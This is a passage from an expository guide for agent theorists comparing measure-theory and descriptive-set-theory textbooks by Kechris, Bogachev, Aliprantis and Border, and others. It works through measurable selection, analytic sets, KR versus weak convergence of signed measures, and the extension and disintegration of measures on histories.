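| Riesz representation | 14.1–14.3 | 488–498 | 9.5; Chapters 10–12 |
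| Spaces of probability measures | 15.1–15.5 | 506–519 | 6.5; Chapters 12 and 14 |
| Correspondences; Berge's theorem | 17.1–17.5 | 556–571 | Chapters 2 and 3 |
| Michael's theorem | 17.11 | 587–591 | 2.19; 6.1 |
| Markov transitions | 19.1–19.3 | 623–631 | Chapters 4 and 15 |

Chapter 14 has the longest chain of prerequisites. Its first section uses AM-spaces, a kind of ordered Banach space from Section 9.5, and Chapter 9 builds on Chapter 8. A reader who works with histories can use the short proof above instead.

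Chapter 19 covers Markov transitions, which measurably assign a probability measure on one space to each point of another. An environment μ is an example. If the action set A and observation set O are finite, there are only countably many finite histories, so measurability is automatic and readers can postpone the chapter. It becomes useful when the environment has a continuous state. Section 19.6 covers transitions whose values are sets of measures, which are closer to what an agent with credal sets uses.

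### A first text or a reference?

Aliprantis and Border's intended readers resemble agent theorists. The publisher describes them as people who could use functional analysis but have no extensive background in it and do not plan to specialise. The first edition grew out of a seminar in mathematical economics at Caltech in 1989–90, and in its preface Aliprantis and Border (1994) suggest using the book for a course in analysis. In the preface to the third edition, they thank participants in graduate seminars at Purdue and Caltech for corrections, so groups of students have worked through at least parts of it.

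The main drawback of Aliprantis and Border as a first text is its order. It doesn't reach probability measures on a metric space until page 505, whereas Billingsley reaches them on page 7.

Recent papers use Aliprantis and Border as a reference. In *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a fleet of vehicles by a probability distribution over states and plan over such distributions. They need the space of distributions to be Polish whenever the state space is, and they cite Theorem 15.15 for this. Caprio and colleagues cite the book for Hahn–Banach separation and a fixed point theorem, Corollary 17.56, but cite Gerald Beer's 1993 book for the compactness of spaces of sets. Two papers can't show how most researchers learned the material, and an author may cite a book for one theorem after studying all of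 it.

A citation by theorem number also needs to name the edition. Aliprantis and Border (1999) warn in the preface to the second edition that reorganising the book forced them to renumber almost every result. The representation theorems moved from Chapter 13 in that edition to Chapter 14 in the third, which added a separate chapter on convexity.

The book works best as a first text in Chapters 5 and 17, which need little beyond the topology in Chapters 2 and 3 and cover material that Billingsley and Villani mostly assume or omit. For probability measures, a newcomer should read Billingsley first and use Chapter 15 to look up individual theorems.

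## When does an agent theorist need Kechris?

An agent theorist needs descriptive set theory, the study of Borel sets and sets built from them, when the observations come from an uncountable set, such as the possible temperatures, and a proof picks a worst environment separately for each observation. If these choices are made carelessly, they may not depend measurably on the observation, and then they don't define an environment.

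The standard graduate text is Kechris (1995), *Classical Descriptive Set Theory*, still in its first edition. Its five chapters are divided into 40 numbered sections, which the publisher lists as chapters. Following the agent papers requires about 70 of its 404 pages.

| Sections | Pages | Contents | Use for agent proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 13–28 | Polish spaces; compact spaces; the hyperspace of compact sets | Read |
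| 7 | 35–40 | Spaces that resemble (A×O)^ω | Optional |
| 10–13 | 65–84 | Borel sets; standard Borel spaces; changes of topology | Read |
| 14–15 | 85–93 | Analytic sets; the isomorphism theorem | Read |
| 17 | 103–119 | Measures on Polish spaces; Δ(X) | Read |
| 18 | 120–128 | Uniformisation, which is selection from a set of pairs | Read 18.A first |
| 20–21 | 137–166 | Infinite games; Borel determinacy | Skip |
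| 29.B | 226–227 | Measurability of analytic sets | Look up |
| 37–39 | 313–345 | The projective hierarchy; projective determinacy | Skip |

The hyperspace in Section 4 is the space K(X) of compact subsets of X, with the topology induced by the Hausdorff distance. A credal set on a compact space X is a point of K(Δ(X)), so a map from observations to credal sets is an ordinary function into a metric space. None of the agent proofs listed earlier uses the projective hierarchy or determinacy.

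### Standard Borel spaces

A measurable space is a set together with a family of subsets, called the measurable sets, that is closed under complements and countable unions. Two measurable spaces are isomorphic if a one-to-one correspondence between them maps measurable sets to measurable sets in both directions. A measurable space is standard Borel if it is isomorphic to a Borel subset of some Polish space. A standard Borel space comes with measurable sets but no particular metric.

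By the isomorphism theorem, two standard Borel spaces are isomorphic exactly when they have the same number of points, and every uncountable one is isomorphic to the interval [0, 1]. Srivastava proves this in *A Course on Borel Sets* by showing that every standard Borel space is isomorphic to a Borel set of infinite 0–1 sequences, and that every uncountable one contains a copy of the whole space of 0–1 sequences. The Schröder–Bernstein argument then combines the two one-to-one maps into an isomorphism.

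We can treat an image, a vector of sensor readings or a whole history as a single real number whenever only measurability matters. Let F(x|h) be the probability that the next observation, coded as a number, is at most x after history h. We can generate this observation by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the smallest y with F(y|h) ≥ u. The result is at most x exactly when F(x|h) ≥ u, so it depends measurably on h and u and has the right distribution. Every environment with standard Borel observations can therefore be written as a measurable function of the history and one random number per step.

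The coding does not preserve the topology. For example, we can code a point of the unit square by alternating the digits of its coordinates, so that (0.49, 0) becomes 0.4090 and (0.499, 0) becomes 0.409090. The points (0.49, 0), (0.499, 0), … converge to (0.5, 0), whose code is 0.5, but their codes converge to 0.40909…. Such a coding doesn't preserve weak convergence or KR distances either.

Recoding also cannot create a worst case. In the earlier example, the agent knows nothing about a whole number N and has loss 1 − 1/N. If we place the numbers 2, 3, 4, … at the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and the number 1 at their limit, 0, the outcomes form a compact space with the same Borel sets as before. But the loss approaches 1 along the sequence and is 0 at the limit, so there is still no worst distribution.

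Any Borel function on a Polish space becomes continuous under some finer Polish topology with the same Borel sets (Kechris, Section 13). This repairs measurability arguments, but a strictly finer topology on a compact metric space is never compact. For example, the loss of the bird that dislikes seeds becomes continuous if we make the event "seeds appear at least once" closed as well as open. But then the sequence whose nth history has seeds only at step n has no convergent subsequence.

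### A worst environment for each observation

Suppose the bird sees a brightness x, uniform between 0 and 1, and then makes its earlier bet with stake s = 2x − 1. Its expected loss is s(p − 0.5), where p, the probability of seeds, lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The worst p is 0.3 when x < 1/2 and 0.9 when x > 1/2. Averaged over x, the worst-case loss is 0.15.

This choice of p jumps, as in the original bet, but it is measurable and defines an environment. If the bird instead stakes 0 at every brightness, every p is equally bad, so we could set p = 0.3 on a set N of brightnesses that is not measurable and p = 0.9 elsewhere. The overall probability of seeds should then be 0.9 minus 0.6 times the length of N, but N has no length. The rule therefore gives no distribution over histories, even though it picks a worst p at every brightness.

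In general, let m be the distribution of the observation x, F(x) the compact set of environments possible after x, and v(x, y) the loss under environment y. Backward induction, which plans from the last step to the first, relies on the equation

max over measurable s of ∫ v(x, s(x)) dm(x) = ∫ max over y in F(x) of v(x, y) dm(x),

where s(x) always lies in F(x). The left side cannot exceed the right. For equality we need a measurable s that picks a worst environment at each x.

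Let F assign a non-empty closed subset of a Polish space Y to each x. By the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, F has a measurable selection if the set of x for which F(x) meets U is measurable for every open U. To prove this, we list a countable dense set r₀, r₁, … in Y and let s₀(x) be the first rₖ within distance 1 of F(x). Given sₙ(x) within 2⁻ⁿ of F(x), let sₙ₊₁(x) be the first rₖ within 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ of F(x) and within 2⁻ⁿ of sₙ(x). Each sₙ is measurable because "rₖ is within δ of F(x)" means that F(x) meets an open ball. The sₙ converge uniformly to a measurable function, whose value at x lies in F(x) because F(x) is closed.

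The set H(x) of worst environments satisfies the theorem's hypothesis when v is measurable in x and continuous in y. To prove this, we apply the theorem repeatedly to get measurable selections g₁, g₂, … whose values are dense in F(x) for every x. The worst-case loss is the supremum of v(x, gᵢ(x)) over i, so it is measurable. H(x) meets a closed set C exactly when, for every n, some gᵢ(x) lies within 1/n of C and has a loss within 1/n of the worst, because compactness gives a subsequence of these points that converges to a point of H(x) in C. The set of x for which H(x) meets C is therefore measurable. The same holds for open sets, since each is a countable union of closed sets, so the theorem applies to H. Kechris proves the selection theorem in Section 12, and Srivastava proves the result about worst points, due to Schäl, in Section 5.3.

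The same theorem covers the unnamed selection in the proof about pullbacks. A pullback requires a proper map g from detailed to coarse states, meaning a continuous map under which the preimage of every compact set is compact. The detailed states that g maps to a coarse state y therefore form a compact set. That set meets a closed set C exactly when y belongs to g(C), which is closed because g is proper.

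Russo, Lee and colleagues give a recent machine-learning example in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026). Their agent makes queries until it can recommend a good answer, such as the spot with the most copper in a soil survey. Actions, observations and recommendations all lie in compact sets. The researchers note that a best action always exists in the finite case, but here they have to prove semicontinuity first. When a task θ can have several perfect answers, they also assume that one can be chosen for each task so that the choice varies continuously with θ.

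That last assumption is stronger than measurability requires. Their loss is lower semicontinuous on a compact space, so the perfect answers to each task form a compact set that varies upper hemicontinuously with the task, and Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski's theorem gives a Borel choice. A continuous choice may not exist. For example, if the task is to minimise θx over x between −1 and 1, the only answer is −1 for positive θ and 1 for negative θ, so every choice is discontinuous at θ = 0.

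### Why a projection may not be Borel

Without compactness, even the worst-case loss may not be a Borel function. Let w(x) be the supremum of v(x, y) over all y. Then w(x) > t exactly when v(x, y) > t for some y, so the set of such x is the projection of a Borel set of pairs. Projections of Borel sets are called analytic sets, and some of them are not Borel. According to Srivastava, Souslin showed this by studying these sets after he noticed that Lebesgue had wrongly assumed they were all Borel.

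The obvious proof fails at intersections. Let Bₙ be the set of pairs (x, y) of real numbers with y > n. Every Bₙ projects onto the whole line, but the intersection of all the Bₙ is empty. The projection of an intersection can therefore be much smaller than the intersection of the projections.

A diagonal argument gives a set that is analytic but not Borel. Let S be the space of infinite sequences of whole numbers. We take as known that the analytic subsets of S are exactly the projections of closed subsets of S×S.

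1. List as V₀, V₁, … the empty set and all sets of pairs (x, β) that we get by fixing a finite beginning of x and a finite beginning of β.
2. For each sequence α in S, let C(α) be the set of pairs that lie in none of V_α(0), V_α(1), …. Every closed subset of S×S is C(α) for some α, so every analytic subset of S is the projection P(α) of some C(α).
3. Let D be the set of all α that belong to P(α). D is analytic, because it is the projection of the closed set of pairs (α, β) that lie in C(α).
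4. If D were Borel, its complement would be Borel and hence analytic, so it would equal P(α) for some α. Then α would belong to D exactly when it did not.

A set E is universally measurable if, for every Borel probability measure m, E lies between two Borel sets with the same probability under m. We can then give E that probability. Every analytic set is universally measurable, so w still has an expectation under every m.

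The proof resembles the earlier argument for tightness of histories with infinitely many observations. A non-empty analytic set E is the image f(S) of a continuous function f. The outer probability of a subset of E under m is the smallest probability of a Borel set that contains it. Given ε > 0, there is an n₀ such that the image of the sequences with first entry at most n₀ misses less than ε/2 of the outer probability of E. There is then an n₁ such that also bounding the second entry by n₁ loses less than ε/4 more, and the later entries are bounded in the same way. The sequences that obey all the bounds form a compact set, and its image is a compact subset of E that misses at most ε. A countable union of such images gives the inner Borel set.

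The Jankov–von Neumann theorem, in Section 18.A of Kechris, gives the matching selection result. For every Borel set B of pairs (x, y) in a product of two Polish spaces, there is a universally measurable function s, defined on the projection of B to the first coordinate, such that (x, s(x)) is in B for every x in that projection. To prove it, we write B as a continuous image of the space of infinite sequences of natural numbers. The sequences that produce a pair with first coordinate x form a closed set, which has a least member in dictionary order, found by minimising the first entry, then the second, and so on. We take s(x) to be the second coordinate of the pair that this least sequence produces.

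For a fixed prior m, we can replace w with a Borel function that equals it with probability 1. The pairs with v(x, y) > w(x) − ε then form a Borel set, so the theorem gives a measurable function that maps almost every x to a nearly worst environment.

"Universally measurable" cannot be strengthened to "Borel" here, even if every F(x) is closed. Srivastava presents an example by Blackwell that uses two disjoint subsets C₁ and C₂ of [0, 1] whose complements are analytic and which no Borel set separates. Suppose environments come in two types, with type 1 available exactly when x is outside C₁ and type 2 exactly when x is outside C₂. Some type is always available because C₁ and C₂ are disjoint. If a Borel selection existed, the set of x at which it picks type 2 would be a Borel set containing C₁ and disjoint from C₂. Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski's hypothesis fails because the set of x where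 type 1 is available is not Borel. When the sets F(x) are compact and their graph is Borel, a theorem of Novikov guarantees a Borel selection.

### Planning against a worst case

A worst-case agent maximises over environments and then minimises over actions, whereas an ordinary controller only minimises. Maximising leads to analytic sets. Minimising then requires projecting a set whose complement is analytic, and the result may be neither analytic nor the complement of an analytic set. The usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether all such projections are universally measurable.

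This difficulty appears in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (2022). The paper proves that nearly optimal universally measurable policies exist for a range of control problems, and extends the results to a class of minimax problems only under analytic determinacy, an additional axiom about games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever. If the set of plays that one player wins is analytic, the axiom guarantees that one of the players has a winning strategy. A theorist who allowed arbitrary Borel sets of environments might therefore need the sections of Kechris that the table marks "skip".

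Credal sets avoid the problem when the loss is continuous, the set of actions is compact, and the credal set is compact and varies continuously with the observation and action. By Berge's theorem, the worst-case loss is then continuous, and so is its minimum over actions. Backward induction therefore stays within the Borel functions.

### Finite actions and observations

If A and O are finite, there are only countably many finite histories, so every function of a finite history is measurable. We can therefore choose a worst response after each history by any rule, and the product formula again gives a measure on (A×O)^ω. This requires no selection theorem, and it also works if O is countably infinite.

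The one exception is a proof that averages over uncountably many policies, with a worst distribution for each, because those distributions still have to be chosen measurably. Credal sets over histories are compact, so if they vary continuously with the policy, the theorem of Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski is enough.

Shreve and Bertsekas (1978) divide control problems along the same lines in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*. Countability assumptions remove every measure-theoretic difficulty. Semicontinuity assumptions guarantee that Borel-measurable optimal policies exist. If the problem is only Borel, the guaranteed policies are optimal, or nearly optimal, only with respect to a given distribution p.

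### Kechris, Srivastava, or Bertsekas and Shreve?

Srivastava's book is the better first text for selection. It assumes only naive set theory, general topology, and some analysis and algebra, and it deliberately avoids games. Sections 2.2–2.3, 3.1–3.3, 4.1, 4.3, 5.1–5.3 and 5.5, about 60 pages in total, cover this section's theorems. However, the book has no section on Δ(X), which Kechris treats in 17.E. Miller's free lecture notes, *Measure theory and countable Borel equivalence relations* (2016), start from Carathéodory's theorem and cover both Δ(X) and analytic sets, reaching them within 26 pages.

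Kechris works well as a reference, and its more than 400 exercises suit a reader who wants to learn the whole subject. Kechris (2026), *Classical Descriptive Set Theory; Corrections and Updates*, dated August 6, is also worth downloading. It fixes misprints, gives a shorter proof by Ronnie Chen that one-to-one Borel images of Borel sets are Borel, and strengthens one of the uniformisation theorems in Section 18.

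Bertsekas and Shreve's *Stochastic Optimal Control* (Academic Press, 1978; republished by Athena Scientific, 1996) treats the selection problem as it arises in planning. In an expository paper, they introduce the problem with a two-stage example in which a controller knows a state x₀ and chooses a control u₀, and a random disturbance then helps determine the next state. The controller's best cost from that next state onwards is an infimum over controls. To evaluate u₀, the controller has to average this infimum over the disturbance, so the infimum must be measurable. Bertsekas and Shreve's solution is to allow universally measurable policies, and *Universally Measurable Policies in Dynamic Programming* reports that this recovers the basic results of the theory, including the existence of nearly optimal policies.

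Mark Davis's review, quoted on the book's web page, recommends the book as an introduction to "the arcane world of analytic sets". A theorist who studies planning over continuous states could begin with Bertsekas's *DP2 Measurability Appendix*, which works through a two-stage example. According to the appendix, the full monograph is freely available online. The monograph's main theory covers a controller that minimises expected cost, so extending it to credal sets still requires Berge's theorem or the selection theorem for compact sets.

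## When is Bogachev needed?

Agent theorists need Bogachev's books for proofs that use signed measures, and for proofs that build or split a distribution over histories when the observations come from an infinite set. About 55 of the 438 pages of text in volume 2 of his *Measure Theory* (2007) bear on agent proofs.

| Sections of volume 2 | Pages | Contents | Use for agent proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
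| 6.9 | 33–43 | Measurable selection | Skip after Kechris or Srivastava |
| 7.7 | 95–99 | Kolmogorov's theorem | Read |
| 8.1 | 175–182 | Weak convergence | Read for signed measures |
| 8.6 | 202–209 | Prokhorov's theorem | Read for signed measures |
| 8.10 (part) | 232–237 | Metrics on spaces of measures | Look up |
| 9.1–9.12 | 267–338 | Transformations of measures | Skip |
| 10.4 | 356–371 | Conditional measures | Read |
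| 10.6–10.7 | 380–389 | Disintegration; transition measures | Read |

Springer's website numbers the pages of both volumes continuously, so Chapter 8 starts on page 584 there but on page 175 of the printed volume.

Kolmogorov's theorem and disintegration also appear, more briefly, in Aliprantis and Border and in Kechris. Bogachev's main addition is the treatment of signed measures. Billingsley and Villani study convergence only for non-negative measures, and Aliprantis and Border's chapter on weak convergence covers only probability measures. The total variation of a signed measure is the mass of its positive part plus the mass of its negative part. By Bogachev's version of Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence in a family of signed measures on a Polish space has a weakly convergent subsequence exactly when the family is tight and its total variations are uniformly bounded.

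### The withdrawn definition

Kosoy and Appel originally used the KR metric in their foundational theory to define when two signed measures are close, but they later withdrew that definition in favour of weak convergence. The two kinds of convergence agree for probability measures on a compact space but differ for signed measures.

The KR norm of a signed measure m is the largest value of m(f) over functions f with Lipschitz constant 1 and values between −1 and 1. Let x be a point, let xₙ be a point at distance 1/n² from x, and let

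mₙ = n(δ_{xₙ} − δ_x),

where δ_x is the point mass at x. Then mₙ(f) = n(f(xₙ) − f(x)), which is at most n × 1/n² = 1/n for every test function f. The function min(d(·, x), 1) attains this bound, so the KR norm of mₙ is 1/n and tends to 0. But the function √d(·, x) is continuous, and its integral is n × √(1/n²) = 1 for every n. So mₙ does not converge weakly to 0.

Optimal transport explains the difference. *A Wasserstein norm for signed measures* (Piccoli, Rossi and Tournus, 2019) interprets the KR norm as the minimum cost of cancelling the positive part of a measure against the negative part. Each unit of mass can either move, at a cost equal to the distance, or disappear, at a cost of 1. Here a mass of n moves a distance of 1/n², so the total cost is 1/n, which tends to 0 even though the mass grows without limit.

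We can build the same example from histories. Let x be the history in which the bird always presses the same lever and never gets seeds, and let x_t be the same history with seeds at step t only. With γ = 0.9, the distance between x and x₁₀₀ is 0.000027, so the measure 194(δ_{x₁₀₀} − δ_x) has a KR norm of about 0.005, but the integral of √d(·, x) is about 1. On histories in which the bird keeps pressing that lever, √d(·, x) is the discounted loss of a bird that has a loss of 1 at every step from the first seeds onwards and discounts by √0.9 ≈ 0.949. A small KR norm for one discount factor therefore puts little constraint on the loss of a slightly more patient bird, unless we also bound the total size of the measure.

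### When the two kinds of convergence agree

On a compact space, KR convergence and weak convergence agree for signed measures whose total sizes have a common bound M. To prove that KR convergence implies weak convergence, take a continuous function f and a Lipschitz function g within ε of f everywhere. Then

|mₙ(f) − m(f)| ≤ 2Mε + |mₙ(g) − m(g)|,

and the last term tends to 0. In the example above, the total size of mₙ is 2n, so no fixed M works. For the converse, the earlier argument with finitely many test functions carries over, again with an error of 2Mε.

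Non-negative measures do not need a separate bound on total mass. The constant 1 is a test function, so KR convergence implies that the total masses converge and therefore stay bounded. The problem arises only for pairs with signed measures, and the extension to Polish spaces avoids those.

On a space that is not compact, the KR and weak topologies can differ even on sets of signed measures with bounded total size. On the real line, let mₙ = δ_{n+1/n} − δ_n for n ≥ 2. Each mₙ has total size 2 and KR norm 1/n, so the sequence converges to 0 in the KR norm. It does not converge weakly to 0, because some bounded continuous function is 0 at every n and 1 at every n + 1/n, and its integral under mₙ is always 1. Afonin and Bogachev (2022) prove in *Kantorovich type topologies on spaces of measures and convergence of barycenters* that the two topologies agree on every set of signed measures that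 is both bounded and tight. The measures mₙ are not tight because their mass moves off to infinity.

The literature uses several names for similar norms. *On a Schur-like property for spaces of measures* (2017) uses the name Fortet–Mourier norm for the one above. The bounded Lipschitz norm, or Dudley norm, is instead defined using functions f whose largest absolute value and Lipschitz constant sum to at most 1. The two norms differ by a factor of at most 2, so they give the same convergent sequences.

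### What the correction changed

The correction did not change which sets count as infradistributions on a compact space. The inequalities m(f) + b ≥ h(f) determine an infradistribution H. Since h is uniformly continuous and Lipschitz functions approximate continuous ones, it is enough to check them for Lipschitz f. KR limits preserve each of these inequalities, so H is also KR-closed. Conversely, any KR-closed convex set is an intersection of weakly closed half-spaces defined by Lipschitz functions, so it is weakly closed.

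The proofs depend on the choice of topology because they separate a point from a closed convex set by a continuous linear function on the space of signed measures. Under weak convergence, these functions are exactly m ↦ m(f) for continuous f, which is why h is a function on C(X). Under the KR norm, only Lipschitz functions f qualify, so moving between H and h would require an extra approximation step each time.

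The weak topology on signed measures does not always come from a metric. *Pills of measure theory on Polish spaces* (Gigli, 2025) gives an example on the whole numbers. Every weak neighbourhood of 0 restricts only finitely many integrals, so it contains measures of total variation 1. The zero measure is therefore in the weak closure of these measures, but no sequence of them converges weakly to it, because a sequence of signed measures here converges weakly only if it converges in total variation.

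Checking the limits of sequences doesn't always show whether a set of signed measures is weakly closed. The foundational theory describes its topology by sequences, but this is enough for its convex sets. On a compact metric space, the Krein–Šmulian theorem implies that a convex set of signed measures is weakly closed if it contains the limits of all its weakly convergent sequences.

### Building a distribution over histories

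With finite A and O, Carathéodory's theorem gives a measure on infinite histories because a cylinder can't split into infinitely many non-empty cylinders. If the observations are real numbers, for example, a cylinder can split this way, so we need a different argument, and two theorems provide one.

**Kolmogorov's extension theorem.** Let A and O be Polish spaces, and for each n let Pₙ be a Borel probability measure on histories of length n. Suppose that for every n, the first n pairs of a history drawn from Pₙ₊₁ have distribution Pₙ. Then there is exactly one Borel probability measure on (A×O)^ω under which the first n pairs have distribution Pₙ for every n.

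Let A and O be any measurable spaces, and suppose a rule gives a distribution for the next pair in A × O after each finite history, with the distribution depending measurably on the history. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, there is exactly one probability measure on infinite histories whose conditional probabilities follow the rule.

Both proofs must show that the probabilities of cylinder events are countably additive. This reduces to showing that if E₁ ⊃ E₂ ⊃ … are events that each depend on finitely many steps, and each has probability above some fixed ε > 0, then some infinite history belongs to all of them.

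The proof of Kolmogorov's theorem uses compactness to find this history. In Gigli's proof, we choose a compact set inside each event so that the total probability lost is below ε. For every n, the first n compact sets then have a nonempty intersection, so by compactness some history belongs to all of them.

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem builds the history one step at a time:

1. For each possible first pair z, let pₙ(z) be the probability of Eₙ given z. For fixed z, pₙ(z) can only fall as n grows, and its average over z is above ε for every n.
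2. By the dominated convergence theorem, the limit of pₙ(z) has an average of at least ε. So there is a first pair z₀ for which the limit is at least ε.
3. Repeat the argument for the second pair, given z₀, to find z₁, and continue in the same way.
4. Each Eₙ depends on only finitely many pairs, so once we have fixed them its conditional probability is 0 or 1. Since it is at least ε, it is 1, and the history z₀z₁z₂… belongs to Eₙ.

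Agent papers specify a policy and an environment by their conditional probabilities, so the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem (Bogachev, Section 10.7) fits them better than Kolmogorov's theorem (Section 7.7). Kolmogorov's theorem is useful when a proof starts with joint distributions, for example ones obtained as limits of other distributions.

Kolmogorov's theorem fails without some condition on the spaces. By the axiom of choice, there are sets D₁ ⊃ D₂ ⊃ … of numbers in [0, 1] that have no number in common, although every Borel set containing any one of them has length 1. Suppose sensor n can display only numbers in Dₙ. For each n, we can define a distribution under which the first n sensors all display the same uniformly distributed number, and these distributions are consistent. If a measure on infinite records extended them, all the sensors would agree with probability 1. No such measure exists,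 because no number belongs to every Dₙ and so the sensors can never all agree.

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem is consistent with this example. If every sensor had a measurable rule giving its conditional distribution after each possible record of the earlier sensors, the theorem would produce the impossible measure. So at least one sensor has no such rule.

Gigli states Kolmogorov's theorem for any number of factors, but his proof assumes that events depending on finitely many coordinates generate all Borel sets of the product. This assumption holds for countably many factors, which is enough for histories. It usually fails for uncountably many, because a single point is then closed but not in the σ-algebra that these events generate.

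### Splitting a distribution: the coin of unknown bias

Disintegration goes in the opposite direction, from a joint distribution to conditional ones. Let X and Y be Polish spaces, T a Borel map from X to Y, m a Borel probability measure on X, and ν the distribution of T(x) when x has distribution m. Then there are probability measures m_y on X, depending measurably on y, such that

- m_y gives probability 1 to the points that T sends to y, for ν-almost every y, and
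- m(f) = ∫ m_y(f) dν(y) for every bounded Borel function f.

Any two such families agree for ν-almost every y. Gigli gives a full proof in about a page:

1. For a Borel set E in X, the quantity m(E ∩ T⁻¹(F)) never exceeds ν(F) for any Borel set F in Y. By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, it is therefore the integral over F of some density ρ_E(y) between 0 and 1. We want ρ_E(y) to be m_y(E).
2. Each density is determined only up to a set of probability 0. If we used all the Borel sets E at once, these exceptional sets could together cover Y. So we choose a countable family of sets that generates the Borel sets, along with countably many compact sets that approximate them from inside.
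3. For almost every y, the numbers ρ_E(y) are then additive over finite unions from this family.
4. The compact sets make them countably additive as well, and Carathéodory's theorem extends them to a measure m_y.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias θ, uniform between 0 and 1, and someone tosses it forever. Let T send each pair of a bias and a sequence of tosses to the bias. The obvious choice for m_θ makes the tosses independent, each landing heads with probability θ. Now change m_θ only at θ = 1/2, so that the coin always lands heads. The new family also satisfies the disintegration theorem, because θ = 1/2 has probability 0. For example, the probability that θ is at most 1/2 and the first toss is heads is the integral of θ from 0 to 1/2, which is 1/8 under both families. Disintegration therefore doesn't determine what to expect from a coin whose bias is exactly 1/2.

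Requiring weak continuity in θ singles out the obvious family. Under that family, a particular record of n tosses with k heads has probability θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is continuous in θ, so m_θ is weakly continuous in θ by the test for finite histories. Any weakly continuous family that agrees with it for almost every θ agrees with it for every θ.

We can also condition on the tosses and ask about the bias. Every finite record has positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines the conditional distribution of the bias. For example, a particular record of 10 tosses with 7 heads has probability 1/1,320, and the expected bias given that record is 2/3. An infinite record has probability 0, so we can't divide by its probability. By the law of large numbers, the conditional distribution is a point mass at the long-run frequency of heads for almost every infinite record. For records in which the frequency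 has no limit, any distribution is allowed.

Conditional distributions can also depend on the map T we condition on, even when continuity determines a unique family for each map. Suppose two coins have independent, uniform biases θ₁ and θ₂, and we learn that they are equal. If we condition on the difference θ₁ − θ₂ being 0, the common bias is uniform, so the next toss is heads with probability 1/2. If we condition on the ratio θ₁/θ₂ being 1, the common bias has density 2θ, and the probability is 2/3. Larger biases can differ by more and still have a ratio close to 1, so conditioning on the ratio gives them more weight.

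Infra-Bayesian updating has a related problem. The update divides only in its final rescaling, but the divisor is 0 if every measure in the set gives the observation probability 0, as happens with an exact reading from a continuous sensor. The theorist then has to either use conditional measures and make the choices they involve, or treat the reading as a noisy one that has positive probability.

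### Bogachev or Dudley?

Bogachev's *Measure Theory* is a good encyclopaedia but a poor first text. Bogachev writes in the preface that the book is not organised for reading from cover to cover, and he calls Chapter 6 a compendium to consult when needed. Volume 2 assumes a university course in functional analysis with some general topology. Some of the book's more than 850 exercises are theorems from research papers, given without hints, so a student should start with those he marks as suitable for self-study. A beginner could use the basic course in volume 1, which is about 100 pages long and assumes only calculus and linear algebra.

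Bogachev's *Weak Convergence of Measures* (2018) is a better starting point for convergence than his longer *Measure Theory*. It has 286 pages, includes the background it needs, and begins with measures on Euclidean space before covering metric spaces. Its third chapter covers metrics on spaces of measures. More than 100 exercises come with hints, solutions or references. But it has no chapter on conditional measures, so it can't replace Chapter 10 of *Measure Theory*.

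*Topologies and measures II* (Fremlin, 2015), one chapter of a multi-volume treatise, is a free alternative to Bogachev for looking up theorems. Section 437 covers spaces of signed measures and their topologies. Most proofs cite earlier results by number, and the theorems often concern spaces far more general than Polish ones, so a newcomer would have to look up many definitions.

Richard Dudley's *Real Analysis and Probability* (Cambridge University Press, 2002) is the better book to work through. It starts with set theory and topology, then develops integration, functional analysis and probability, all in one volume. Later chapters cover conditional expectations, weak convergence on separable metric spaces, the KR distance, stochastic processes and analytic sets. Gigli recommends both Dudley and Bogachev's 2018 book for further reading. Dudley concentrates on probability measures, so a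 reader who finishes his book still needs Bogachev for the signed measures in the 2020 proofs.

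## Where do the books overlap, and can a shorter text replace them?

Nine of the twelve theorems in the table below appear in at least two of the five books, often with different hypotheses. The numbers are chapters in Villani's 2009 book and sections in Billingsley's second edition, Aliprantis and Border's third edition, Kechris's 1995 book and volume 2 of Bogachev's *Measure Theory*. "Metric", "Polish" and "general" give the kind of space each account covers, where "general" means the space needs no metric. A star marks the easiest account, and a dash marks a book that omits the theorem or mentions it only in passing.

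| Theorem | Billingsley | Villani | Aliprantis and Border | Kechris | Bogachev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riesz representation | — | — | 14.1–14.3, general ★ | — | 7.8–7.11, general |
| Portmanteau theorem | 2, metric ★ | — | 15.1, metric | 17.E, Polish | 8.2, general |
| Δ(X) is compact or Polish when X is | 6, Polish | 6, Polish | 15.3, both | 17.E, both ★ | 8.9, general |
| Prokhorov's theorem | 5, metric; converse Polish ★ | 4, Polish, stated only | 15.5, Polish | — | 8.6, Polish, signed measures |
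| Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality | — | 5–6, Polish ★ | — | — | 8.10, metric |
| Hausdorff distance | — | — | 3.16–3.17, metric ★ | 4, Polish | — |
| Separation of convex sets | — | — | 5.9–5.14, general ★ | — | — |
| Berge's maximum theorem | — | — | 17.5, general ★ | — | — |
| Michael's selection theorem | — | — | 17.11, general ★ | — | — |
| Measurable selection | — | — | 18.3, Polish | 12, Polish ★ | 6.9, Polish |
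| Disintegration | — | — | — | 17, standard Borel | 10.4–10.6, general ★ |
| Kolmogorov's extension theorem | — | — | 15.6, Polish | 17, standard Borel | 7.7, general ★ |

Aliprantis and Border's book lacks only Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality and disintegration, and Bogachev's covers both. A theorist who wants only two of the books for reference should choose these, but they are a poor pair to learn from because the easiest accounts of weak convergence, optimal transport and selection are in the other three.

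### Words that change meaning

Billingsley, Villani and Bogachev use "weak convergence" for what Aliprantis and Border call convergence in the weak* topology. In functional analysis, a sequence in a Banach space converges weakly if the value of every continuous linear functional on the space converges. On the space of signed measures, m ↦ m(B) is such a functional for each Borel set B. The point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … don't converge weakly to the point mass at 1 in the functional-analysis sense, because they all give the set {1} probability 0.

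*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (Landsman, 2026), a graduate course for physicists and mathematicians, uses the name τ-topology for the topology that makes m(B) continuous in m for every measurable set B. This topology is finer than the probabilists' weak topology and in general doesn't come from a metric.

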